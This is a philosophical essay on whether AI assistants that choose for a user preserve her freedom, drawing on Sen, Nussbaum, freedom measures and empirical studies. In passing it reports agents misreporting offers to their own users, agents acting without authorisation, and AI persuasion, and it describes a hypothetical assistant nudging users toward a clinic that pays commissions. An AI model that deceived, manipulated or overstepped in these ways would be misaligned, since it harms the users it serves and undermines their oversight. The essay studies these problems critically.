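This can happen without any firm intending it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models, choosing from the same products, gave sellers very different market shares. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) concludes that superficial cues easily sway agents' choices. If Ruth would be booked at a different clinic when her provider switched to another model, then her booking depends partly on the model and not just on her.

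The other party can interfere too. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that developers have trained agents to help whomever they are talking to, which is the wrong habit when an agent is on the phone with a company its user has a dispute with. An agent that follows its user's preferences more closely can also reveal more about them. The agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment played their shoppers so faithfully that they revealed what the shoppers would pay, and a seller could use that to raise the price.

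Training creates a further gap. Developers rarely know what each user would have chosen, so they cannot directly reward a model for doing it. They have to reward something they can measure, such as finished tasks or users' approval. Sen's condition can still be met. Like Pettit's stockbroker, who fears dismissal, an assistant that seeks Ruth's approval can give her effective freedom if she would approve only of what she would have chosen.

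But people also approve of outcomes they would not have chosen. In Anthropic's trial, agents based on a weaker model got worse prices, yet users rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one round and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred the weaker one's deals. An assistant trained on their satisfaction would have learned little about whether they could have done better. Pan and colleagues also found that agents misled or put unfounded pressure on their own users in 14.3% of games where a user was present. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. If Ruth relies on a veto, she needs an accurate record, and approval based on a false one is not evidence that she got what she would have chosen.

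In 2026, AI developers also reported agents that did things no one had authorised, so good instructions do not guarantee that an agent's actions will depend on them.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use a random sample of real decisions. For each one, the assistant would record what it was about to do, and the user would then go through the documents and decide for herself without seeing the assistant's answer. Peng and colleagues did something similar with survey questions, but the answers had no consequences for the participants. Researchers running the new test would then look separately at users who chose what most people in their position reject. They would also ask some users to decide similar matters two weeks later to measure how consistent each person's choices are.

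They would also have to change one thing at a time. If a user's preference changed while her age, income and past purchases stayed the same, the assistant's decision should change with it. If a clinic began to pay the provider a commission while the user's preference stayed the same, the decision should not change.

If an assistant passed both checks, and predicted unusual choices about as reliably as the people who made them repeated them, Ruth could have effective freedom through it in decisions of that kind. She would not have it if the assistant did no better for people with unusual choices than a system that gives everyone the popular option, no matter how often her own results happened to suit her. If people gave very different answers two weeks apart with nothing else changed, as some might about a knee operation, a poor score would not show a flaw in the assistant, because they had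 no settled choice for it to follow.

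## What is lost when the outcome stays the same

Suppose an assistant passes both checks and Ruth lets it plan her Saturdays as well. Her new knee has healed, and this Saturday she could go on a hike, go to a concert or rest at home. The assistant correctly predicts that she would choose the hike, signs her up with a walking group and puts the meeting point in her diary. She goes and has a good day. If she has lost anything by leaving the choice to the assistant, it must be something other than the hike or her enjoyment of it.

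Under the capability approach, a person may lose several things when an AI decides for her, even if the outcome is the same. She may have fewer options, even if she would not have taken the ones she lost. Choosing may be part of a good life, and she did not do the choosing. She may care about succeeding through her own efforts. The process can also be unfair even when the decision turns out well.

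### Options she would not have taken

Sen objected that, under standard consumer theory, a shopper loses nothing when every option but her favourite is taken away. In that theory, her budget set, which contains every combination of goods she can afford, is only as valuable as the best combination in it. By this reasoning, Ruth would be as well off as before if the orchestra cancelled the concert and builders next door made rest impossible, since she was going to hike anyway.

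Sen thinks this confuses separate questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom adds to her well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society. One can reasonably say that losing two options she didn't want doesn't harm Ruth's interests, but it doesn't follow that she is as free as before, because she has less to choose from.

Whether that matters depends on why we value freedom. Some people value it for what it produces and others for itself, and Sen points out that both views are found on the left and the right. Milton Friedman defended free choice mainly for what he called its "fecundity", and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified it by its effects on the allocation of resources. James Buchanan, who favoured markets, and Karl Marx both thought that freedom mattered apart from its results. If freedom mattered only for its results,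 Ruth would have nothing to regret, because her assistant gives her the same results as her own choice would have.

Sen writes x/S for choosing x from the menu S, so that the description of what a person gets includes the options she didn't choose. If the menu shrinks to T, she may still choose x, but she has x/T instead. Gandhi's fast is the clearest case, since a person with nothing to eat cannot fast. Sen also says he might read *The Times* when he could read any paper. If the government allowed people to read only *The Times*, he might want a different paper, and if he couldn't get one, he might read none.

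This breaks a rule that many economists treat as part of rationality. Under this rule, someone who picks an option from a large menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. Sen can reply that reading *The Times* by choice and reading it because the government has banned its rivals are different options, so he has not contradicted himself. But he acknowledges that if every change to the menu turns each option into a new one, no option ever appears on two menus, and no choice can break the rule.

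If Ruth's defenders say that she wanted "a hike that she chose herself", which the assistant failed to provide, they too need a reason to think that this detail matters. Otherwise, we could invent a loss for anybody by adding details to the outcome, such as "a hike that someone booked on a Tuesday". We have a reason in the case of fasting, because a fast can only be a protest or sacrifice if food is available.

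Sen's notation also leaves out who chose. The concert and the sofa are still available when the assistant picks the hike, so the result is x/S whether Ruth or the assistant picked it.

### Three ways to measure a menu

Economists have also tried to measure how much freedom a menu of options offers, and *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) surveys the main methods. Ruth's Saturday is simple enough to apply them to. She currently ranks the hike first, the concert second and rest third, but by Saturday morning she might rank them in the reverse order. We can use the methods to ask how much more freedom she has with all three options than with only the hike.

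The simplest method is to count the options, which gives three against one. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that this method, though it sounds crude, follows from three assumptions that look fairly reasonable. The first is that all menus with one option offer the same freedom. The second is that adding another option to such a menu gives more freedom. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, never changes which of them offers more.

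A menu with only the hike offers as much freedom as a menu with only the concert, so the two must still tie if we add rest to both. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size tie, and from there it is easy to show that larger menus offer more freedom than smaller ones. Foster finds that this result depends mostly on the assumption about one-option menus. If we weaken the other two assumptions, we still have to measure freedom by counting options, except that extra options may stop adding freedom once the menu reaches a certain size. Yet the assumption about one-option menus is the hardest to accept, because it means that Ruth is exactly as free on a day when she can only hike as on a day when she can only lie in a hospital bed.

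A different method values a menu by its best option, as consumer theory does. Foster scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself, so the hike scores 3, the concert 2 and rest 1. The full menu and a menu with only the hike both score 3.

Foster calls the remaining method "effective freedom", but he uses the term differently from Sen. His method compares menus for someone whose preferences are not yet settled. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every ranking she might have. It offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of those rankings. The table applies each method to some of the menus Ruth might have.

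| Menu | Number of options | Score of best option, current ranking | Score of best option, reverse ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, concert, rest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hike, rest | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hike only | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Concert only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On Foster's measure, the full menu gives Ruth more effective freedom than the hike alone because she might wake up wanting to rest. But it gives her no more than the menu of hike and rest, since the concert isn't at the top of either ranking. An extra option adds effective freedom only if she might like it better than everything she already has. Some menus also can't be ranked against each other on this measure, such as the hike alone and the concert alone, because each is better under one ranking.

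Kenneth Arrow proposed settling such cases with probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ruth will still want to hike on Saturday, and that the scores measure how much she likes each option. The hike alone is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 2.8, while the full menu is worth 3 and the concert alone is worth 2. If she were certain to want the hike, it would be worth 3 by itself, and she would lose nothing by having no other option. On this approach, unchosen options are valuable as insurance, and people with predictable tastes need less of it. Predictable people are also the easiest for an assistant to serve, so on Arrow's approach the people it serves best need a menu least.

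So far, Ruth can wait until Saturday morning to choose. If she has to book on Monday, before she knows how she will feel, different options become valuable. Foster, following Sen, considers a cautious person who judges each option by the least it could be worth. The hike and rest could each turn out to be worth 1, but the concert is worth 2 whatever happens. The concert, which added nothing when she could wait, is therefore the safest booking. If the assistant could predict on Monday what she would want by Saturday, it would give her a better day than she could reliably book for herself.

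Sen has been wary of turning capability into a number. Gilardone (2016), in *Amartya Sen*, points out that Sen carefully avoided the word "capability" in his formal work on menus and preferences. In a conversation she quotes, he said, "I do not propose a formula; I am pointing to a certain space." Foster is more hopeful and thinks measures like these could provide a theoretical basis for measuring capability. The measures are useful here because they make clear what someone has to believe about unchosen options to say that Ruth has lost something, though they do not settle whether Ruth should believe it.

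### The same menu in someone else's hands

If the assistant controls Ruth's menu of options instead, it works out on Saturday morning how she ranks them. If she still wants to hike, it keeps the booking. If her ranking has reversed, it cancels and lets her sleep. The best option scores 3 under both rankings, as it does when Ruth controls the menu herself. The number of options is also the same if we count everything the assistant could arrange for her.

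An assistant that sent Ruth hiking every week, whatever she preferred, would score 3 under her current ranking and 1 under the reverse ranking, the same as a menu containing only the hike. Foster's measure therefore distinguishes an assistant that follows her preferences from one that happens to suit her today. But the score is the same whether Ruth or the assistant chooses.

Foster acknowledges that his measure assumes a person can choose freely from the menu once she knows her preferences, and he sets aside questions about the process. But he thinks those questions matter, and gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. Society may have closed most other careers to her as unsuitable for women, people in her village may have pressed her to follow the local chieftain's wishes, or an official may have picked the job for her. Even if she would have become a teacher anyway,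 he thinks these facts may change how we evaluate the result, because she had little autonomy and was exposed to luck and other people's whims.

Ruth's assistant chooses for her, like the official, but she isn't exposed to luck or whims in the same way because we assume it follows her preferences. An unfair process might still wrong somebody else, even if nothing in Ruth's own options would reveal it. Suppose the walking group has one place left and offers it only to people whose assistants can reply within a minute. Ruth gets the hike she would have chosen, while her neighbour, who has no assistant, never hears about it.

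It is coherent to say that a menu the assistant chooses from isn't Ruth's, and that she should score nothing for it. But this position already assumes that it matters who chooses, so the low score can't be a reason to believe that it does.

AI researchers have a measure called empowerment that does depend on who acts. A person's empowerment is the most information her actions can carry about what happens next. In symbols, it is the maximum of I(A; O), the information shared by her action A and the outcome O, over all the ways she could assign probabilities to her actions. If she has n actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ n bits. If the same thing happens whatever she does, it is zero.

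When Ruth chooses between the hike, the concert and rest, her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It is the same if the assistant books the hike but she can replace it with either of the others. If her veto only lets her cancel the hike and stay at home, she has two possible outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant acts on its prediction and she has no veto, nothing she does that day changes the outcome, so her empowerment is zero.

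| Arrangement | Options available | Best option under current and reverse rankings | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth chooses from three | 3 | 3 and 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Assistant predicts, and she can switch to any option | 3 | 3 and 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Assistant predicts, and she has no veto | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| Only the hike is available | 1 | 3 and 1 | 0 |

We can measure the connection between Ruth's preferences and the outcome in the same units. If both rankings are equally likely, learning that she went hiking rather than resting tells us which ranking she had. That is 1 bit of information, whether she or the assistant made the choice. So when Ruth has no veto, the assistant preserves the connection between what she prefers and what happens, which is what Sen means by effective freedom. But it removes the connection between what she does and what happens, which is freedom as control.

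Empowerment has its own problems as a measure of freedom. Like counting, it ignores what the options are worth, so three equally dull walks would also give Ruth 1.58 bits. It also includes influence she doesn't know about. Suppose the assistant reads her messages and would cancel the hike if she complained to her sister about sore feet. Her empowerment is then above zero, because her actions carry some information about her Saturday, but hardly anyone would call this control when she doesn't know the complaint would have that effect.

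### Choosing as something a person does

Empowerment can show that Ruth's position has changed, but not that it has changed for the worse. Sen suggests that choosing may itself be an important functioning. He mentions Aristotle, who held that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. If choosing is one of Ruth's functionings, like nourishment and mobility, then she loses something when she goes on the same Saturday hike without having chosen it. The capability approach can record this loss without new concepts.

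However, the fact that an ability is distinctively human does not show that using it is good, since filing tax returns is distinctively human too. A better argument starts with things that nobody else can do for us. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister, and the assistant correctly predicts that Ruth would apologize and sends the letter she would have written. If her sister found out, she would probably feel cheated, even though Ruth would have used the same words. An apology matters to the person who receives it partly because the other person decided to make it. Something similar is true of promises and some gifts. In these cases, having the assistant decide changes the outcome, because the person's own decision is part of what the recipient wants.

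A hike is different because the hills and the company are the same whoever booked it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) allows for both kinds of case by letting people's preferences depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. In one of his examples, a guest arrives at a garden party and sees one very comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host made him sit in it, but he would not rush to take it himself.

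The guest would rather have someone else choose, so this example supports the view that it matters who chooses, but not that choosing for oneself is always better. It also creates a puzzle for the assistant, because if it chooses as the guest would have, it will put him in a worse chair, and he would prefer it to take the good one. The other guests may judge his manners by the assistant's choice, though, in which case he has the same reason to hold back as before.

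Sen also distinguishes between the success of a person's goals and success that she helps to bring about. Suppose Ruth wants the council to keep her local clinic open. Her goal succeeds if the clinic stays open for any reason, but the success is partly hers if it stays open because she organized a petition. Sen also describes someone who wants to speak for himself in a debate even though he knows somebody who could express his views better. Ruth's assistant could probably write a better speech about the clinic than she could. She should let it do so if she only wants the clinic to stay open, but she should write and give the speech herself if she wants to take part in saving it.

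This makes it harder to argue that a perfect assistant would deprive Ruth of something. Given how she feels about the speech, such an assistant would leave it to her. It would also leave her Saturdays to her if she enjoyed planning them. Any loss she cares about would give the assistant a reason to ask her, so if it goes ahead without asking, either it has misread her or she didn't mind. To say that she loses something even when she doesn't mind, we have to claim that choosing is good for people whether or not they care about it.

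### Nussbaum's stronger claim

Nussbaum's version of the capability approach comes closer to this claim, because her list of central capabilities sets out what every society owes its members, whatever their tastes. One of them is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life. She thinks it should be part of all the others. She objects that people who are well nourished but have no say in planning their own nutrition and health are being looked after like infants.

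Delegating one Saturday does not put Ruth in this position. She still has plans, and the assistant in a sense consults them when it predicts what she would do. But suppose it also chose her treatments, her friends and the town she lived in. She could still reflect on what makes a good life, but her reflections would affect her life only through the assistant's predictions. She would lose practical reason gradually, over many decisions that were each too minor to complain about, and it is hard to name the one at which she would have lost it. She might also lose the skill of planning.

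Nussbaum's list contains capabilities, not functionings, so a society may satisfy it even if people leave some of them unused. Ruth therefore keeps her capability for practical reason if she can take back any decision, even if she rarely does. Without a veto, she loses that capability in whatever the assistant controls. Gilardone reports the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's point that if almost nobody in a social group uses an option, we have good reason to ask whether they really have it. This is a useful test of whether a right to take decisions back is real. If users with arthritis never overruled their assistants while other users often did, we should suspect that something was stopping them.

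Nussbaum's list of capabilities also includes control over one's environment, both political and material. The political side is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. If the assistant filled in Ruth's postal ballot exactly as she would have, the election would have the same result, but most people would find this much worse than the assistant booking a hike for her. Part of the reason is security, since anyone who could fill in ballots for millions of people could steal an election. Even if that never happened, the objection would remain that Ruth did not take part in the election. Nussbaum's requirement is about participation, so a correctly completed ballot does not meet it.

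The material side includes holding property. Ruth still legally owns her savings when the assistant moves them between accounts, just as a client still owns the shares her stockbroker trades. But if Ruth cannot reverse the transfers, she owns the money without being able to direct it, which is much less than people usually expect from ownership.

Delegation may also change what Ruth has to answer for. Gilardone emphasizes that Sen, in his later work, describes capability as a kind of power. She argues that capability in this sense brings moral obligations and no longer represents personal advantage at all. Because Ruth is able to pay her nephew's fees, he can ask her why she doesn't, and thank her if she does. If the assistant makes each payment based on a prediction that she cannot reverse, he can thank her for setting it up, but it is less clear that he can thank her for this year's payment.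 Some people would be relieved to have less to answer for, but the arrangement still changes her relationship with her nephew, even though he receives the same money on the same day.

### What people give up to keep a decision

If people value choosing for its own sake, some should be willing to pay to choose for themselves. But someone may also pay because she believes she decides better than others and so expects a better result.

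Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants could keep a decision about a risky project or delegate it to another person, and they stated the minimum effort that person would have to put in for them to delegate. At that minimum, a participant finds two gambles equally attractive, one in which she decides and one in which the other person does. The researchers then asked her to value the same two gambles with no decision attached. If she now values the delegated gamble more, the difference must be the compensation she required for giving up the decision.

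Suppose a participant can make a decision herself and get a gamble worth £10 to her. She gives up the decision only if the other person offers a gamble that she values at £11.50 or more. The extra £1.50 is the value she places on making the decision. It cannot reflect a belief that she would do better, because she can see both gambles and knows the odds. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decisions in this way.

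This is good evidence that people care about making decisions, but it does not show why. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), tested several motives. People who placed a higher value on deciding tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when the decisions were about losses, a stronger preference for other people not interfering. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive.

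The difference between these motives matters when the delegate is a machine. People who mainly object to interference by others may not mind an assistant that has no will of its own, but people who want to determine their own affairs gain nothing from replacing a human delegate with a machine. The thesis gives more support to self-determination as the motive, since the link with interference appeared only for losses. The finding about paternalism does not quite fit Begon's view, which defends control mainly as a protection against paternalism. But her argument concerns how governments should treat people, and it could be correct even if few people are thinking of paternalism when they keep a decision for themselves.

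How much people value deciding also seems to depend on the situation. In similar experiments with teams, those that agreed easily often placed no significant value on keeping the decision, while teams with internal conflicts valued it very highly. If individuals are at all like teams, keeping a decision may matter most to them when someone contests it. Ruth and her assistant never disagree, so she might not miss her decisions much.

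Recent experiments with AI delegates are suggestive but do not isolate the value of choosing. The people in *Choose Your Agent* who preferred an AI adviser to a delegate may have wanted to keep the decision, or may not have expected the delegate to do well. The employees in Anthropic's trial were mostly content, which suggests that they did not much miss making the choices themselves, at least about second-hand belongings. Neither experiment asked people what they would pay to make a decision themselves rather than leave it to a machine that they knew would choose exactly as they would.

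### When choosing is a burden

In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen says that more choice can "bemuse and befuddle" someone and make her life more wretched. A long menu takes more time to read, and a good option is easier to miss among many bad ones. A tired person may also pick whatever stands out. Foster says that a larger menu gives people a better opportunity, as long as the extra time and effort of deciding are not too great. For Ruth, who had a drawer full of forms, they often were too great.

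Another burden is having to choose before one is ready. Sen points out that people may have to act before they have finished judging their options. The hospital wants an answer by Friday, and Ruth still can't say whether an earlier operation is worth a week with her sister. An assistant can relieve her of the deadline, but it can't follow a choice she has not made. It can only rule out any option that is worse than another by every standard she accepts. If more than one option remains, it has to pick on some other basis, and we can no longer say that it did what she would have chosen.

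Some choices are painful to make even when a person knows what she would choose. A woman may be sure that doctors should stop treating her dying husband and still dread having to tell them so. She might much prefer that they make the same decision without asking her. If so, having to choose would make her worse off, and it would be wrong to count losing the choice as a harm.

A veto may not help her, because if she knows she could still stop the doctors, she is also responsible for letting their decision stand. To escape that burden, she may need an arrangement she cannot reverse, which is the kind of delegation that looked most threatening in Ruth's case. Even if it helps her here, it is not necessarily a good arrangement for choosing where to live or whom to see.

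Choosing may have value of its own even when it is a burden. Sen distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how it affects her well-being, so he can say that the woman at the bedside would have more freedom if the doctors asked her, but would be worse off. Burdensome choices do count against the simpler claim that an outcome is always better if the person chose it herself. It is more plausible that people benefit from deciding which choices to make themselves. Ruth did this when she handed over her electricity bill, and she could do it again by telling the assistant to ask her only about operations.

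### Testing whether choosing has value of its own

Researchers could improve on the existing experiments by first removing participants' doubts about the outcome. Participants would use an assistant for several months, and make many of the same decisions themselves without seeing its answers, until they had good evidence that it chose as they did. The researchers would then ask how much each participant would pay to make the next decision herself. If people were no longer willing to pay once they trusted the assistant, their apparent taste for choosing was probably doubt about the outcome.

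If participants kept paying to avoid delegating, the researchers could replace the assistant with a human who matched their choices equally well. Paying much more to keep the decision from the human would suggest that people mainly dislike having others involved in their affairs, while paying a similar amount in both cases would suggest that they want to choose for themselves. The decisions should range from Saturday plans to medical treatment, because someone may care a lot about choosing a treatment and not at all about choosing a concert.

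People can also pay for something by mistake, so the researchers should explain to them afterwards that they would have had the same result without paying, and ask if they would pay again. Those who said no would be admitting that they had not really wanted what they paid for. If people still said yes after thinking about it, that would show that making the choice was one of the things they valued. Under Sen's approach, losing the chance to make it could then count in the same way as losing any other functioning that a person has reason to value.

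The experiment would not refute the view that choosing is good even for people who would pay nothing for it. That view needs an argument, and the best ones come from apologies, votes and gifts, where what we care about includes the person's own decision. Such an argument is much harder to find for the hike. If we assume that the assistant is accurate and nobody can misuse it, almost the only remaining objection is that Ruth might have liked to decide for herself, and in that case an assistant that followed her preferences would have asked her.

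## What long delegation does to preferences, skills and shared control

The case so far assumes that Ruth's preferences and abilities don't change. After ten years with her assistant, she may want different things because of what it has told her, and she may have forgotten how to fill in a hospital form. By then, most other patients may also have assistants, and the hospital may no longer answer the telephone. Even if the assistant always did exactly what she would choose, she could end up less free than when she began.

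### Nora's tastes

In Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald lets his wife Nora do almost anything she likes. He forbids her macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Qizilbash recounts that Pettit uses the marriage to illustrate dependence on another's goodwill, since Torvald could stop indulging her at any time. Qizilbash also asks what has happened to Nora's wishes. Near the end of the play, she tells Torvald that he arranged everything to suit himself, and that "I came to have the same tastes as yours … or I pretended to". She says she was never happy, and she leaves him to educate herself.

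If Nora only pretended to share Torvald's tastes, she had wishes of her own that he never satisfied, and a good enough assistant could have discovered them. If she really came to share his tastes, she had no other wishes to discover. An assistant that followed her preferences would then have furnished the house as Torvald liked it, because Nora preferred it that way. By Sen's definition she would have had effective freedom, although Torvald had in effect chosen what she wanted.

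Philosophers and economists call such preferences adaptive, because people form them by adjusting to their circumstances. Sen worries that people with few options often lower their expectations, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well they live. The prisoner who comes to like his cell is one example, though nobody else gains much from his new preference. Torvald, however, gained an agreeable wife, and the firm behind an assistant could similarly gain from its users' adapted tastes.

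Suppose 100 patients use the same assistant. At first, 70 prefer the clinic nearest home and 30 prefer one that pays the assistant's provider a commission. The assistant mentions the second clinic's good reviews slightly more often, and after a year 80 patients prefer that clinic. The assistant always books the clinic each patient prefers, and would have booked the other if she had preferred it. It would therefore pass a test that changed a patient's preference and checked whether the booking changed too. We would notice the problem only by asking why so many patients changed their minds.

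Under the capability approach, Nora lacked an education, whatever she preferred. It is harder to describe what the patients have lost, because both clinics remain open to all of them. We would have to count the ability to form one's own preferences as a capability, as Nussbaum does by including practical reason in her list.

Writing for the IEA, a British free-market think tank, Mark Pennington objects that Sen's use of adaptive preferences points towards paternalism, because if people's choices do not reveal their true interests, someone else has to say what those interests are. He compares Sen with the "libertarian paternalists" who want to nudge people out of eating fatty food, and includes public education among the interventions that Sen's view invites. This is a good reason not to build an assistant that overrules Ruth whenever it judges her preferences to be adaptive. But Nora changed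 her life without anyone overruling her. She needed to see her marriage differently and to be able to leave it, and other people can help with both without deciding what she ought to want.

### Influence that a person would accept

Ruth's tastes came from her parents, her sister, her schoolteachers and advertising. If influence alone stopped a preference from being hers, she would have no preferences of her own for the assistant to follow. So we can't object to the assistant merely because it changes what she wants.

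We can ask whether Ruth would accept the influence if she knew how it worked. Suppose the assistant mentions a walking group for people with new knees, and she comes to love hiking. She would probably be grateful to learn where her taste came from. Now suppose the assistant mentioned the group because the organizer paid the assistant's provider, and left out a choir she would have liked more. She may enjoy hiking just as much, but she has reason to resent how she came to it.

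The influence may also have shaped the person who reflects on it. In the third year of her marriage, Nora might have approved of all the ways Torvald had shaped her tastes. Begon's objection to Olsaretti, that brainwashing can produce endorsement, applies here. We also can't trust a judgement just because it comes last, since anger can distort a person's view of her marriage as much as devotion can. It would help if Ruth could reflect using information the assistant did not select, and with people who have no stake in her answer. If she still loves hiking after hearing about the choir and the payment, the preference has a much better claim to be hers.

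Ruth's preferences can pass this test even if they were influenced, so the test avoids the objection that something shapes every preference. But to apply it, someone has to find out what the assistant told her and what it left out, and Ruth can rarely do that from memory.

### How far AI can change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted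 them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, many of them came back to train against it, but it still beat them. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed. This cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

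Although people might well accept being persuaded by facts, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (r = 0.05). Because they could not tell which claims were false, they could not have applied the test of acceptable influence during the conversation.

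Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21p and canvassers increased them by 7p. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

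A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's tastes permanently. But Ruth talks to her assistant every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical effect may depend on how often people talk to AI. The experiments could also be a poor guide to her case because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, it argued about public policy, and the participants were not familiar with it or dependent on it.

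Persuasion leaves Ruth's veto intact but may make her less likely to use it. She may feel that the early operation is a mistake but hardly be able to say why. If she asks the assistant why it accepted, it can give her a dozen reasons in a second, and she then has to weigh them against that feeling. The experiments did not test whether people give up correct doubts about decisions an AI has already made for them, which is what we most need to know about delegation with a veto.

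### Regret in real conversations

Some people tell an AI that they have come to reject its influence, though they rarely tell researchers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Claude models to classify the conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

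They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation could disempower a user in this sense if, for example, the AI confirms her delusion or she asks it to decide whether she is a good person. By this definition, Ruth can defer to her assistant without being disempowered, so long as what it does fits her values.

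Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users had the AI write all their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them, and they came back for the next message 50 or 100 times.

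About one conversation in 5,600 contained signs that a user had done something that did not fit their values. Some people sent messages that the AI had drafted and afterwards wrote things like "it wasn't me". This is the closest evidence we have of influence that people reject on reflection. The figure probably misses many cases, since users may never regret what they did, or may not return to the same conversation to say so. But because these cases are so rare, a few misclassified conversations could also inflate the figure. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which still leaves room for error.

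Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's long-term interests, but they acknowledge that people may have a robust wish to defer. People can also approve of an arrangement that leaves someone else in control of their choices, as Nora might have done for years with Torvald.

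These findings give Ruth more reason to worry about a quarrel with her sister than about her bills, and a veto can't undo the effect of a letter her sister has already read. The study could not follow individual people across conversations, so we can't tell from it whether anyone gradually lost the ability to write their own letters. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers do not know why.

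### Skill after the help stops

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make a person less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Ruth could happily forget how to fill in an insurance form if she never had to do it again. But if she wants to take a decision back from the AI, she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what she would prefer, and sometimes do the job herself.

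The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began to use AI to highlight possible growths. The software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

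*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study by Zhou (2025), notes that the patients in the two periods may have differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. This should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the result more striking. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

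Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied in a letter that the doctors may have been reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably spots growths, it makes sense for doctors to spend less time practising this and to concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was a way to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

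A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced doctors did so 28.3% of the time before they had the software and 27.2% of the time after they gave it up. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used it, but afterwards they were no better or worse than before once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors ended with a lower rate and five with a higher one. (In a much smaller Polish study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy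 training*, report that training with AI improved later work.)

The two larger studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, the loss would weaken Ruth's veto more than her ability to leave. With a veto, she is like the Polish doctors, because the assistant deals with most letters and she must occasionally judge one herself. If she stopped using the assistant and did her own paperwork for several months, her skill might return, as long as her hands and patience allowed her to practise. But she would get little practice with decisions about operations.

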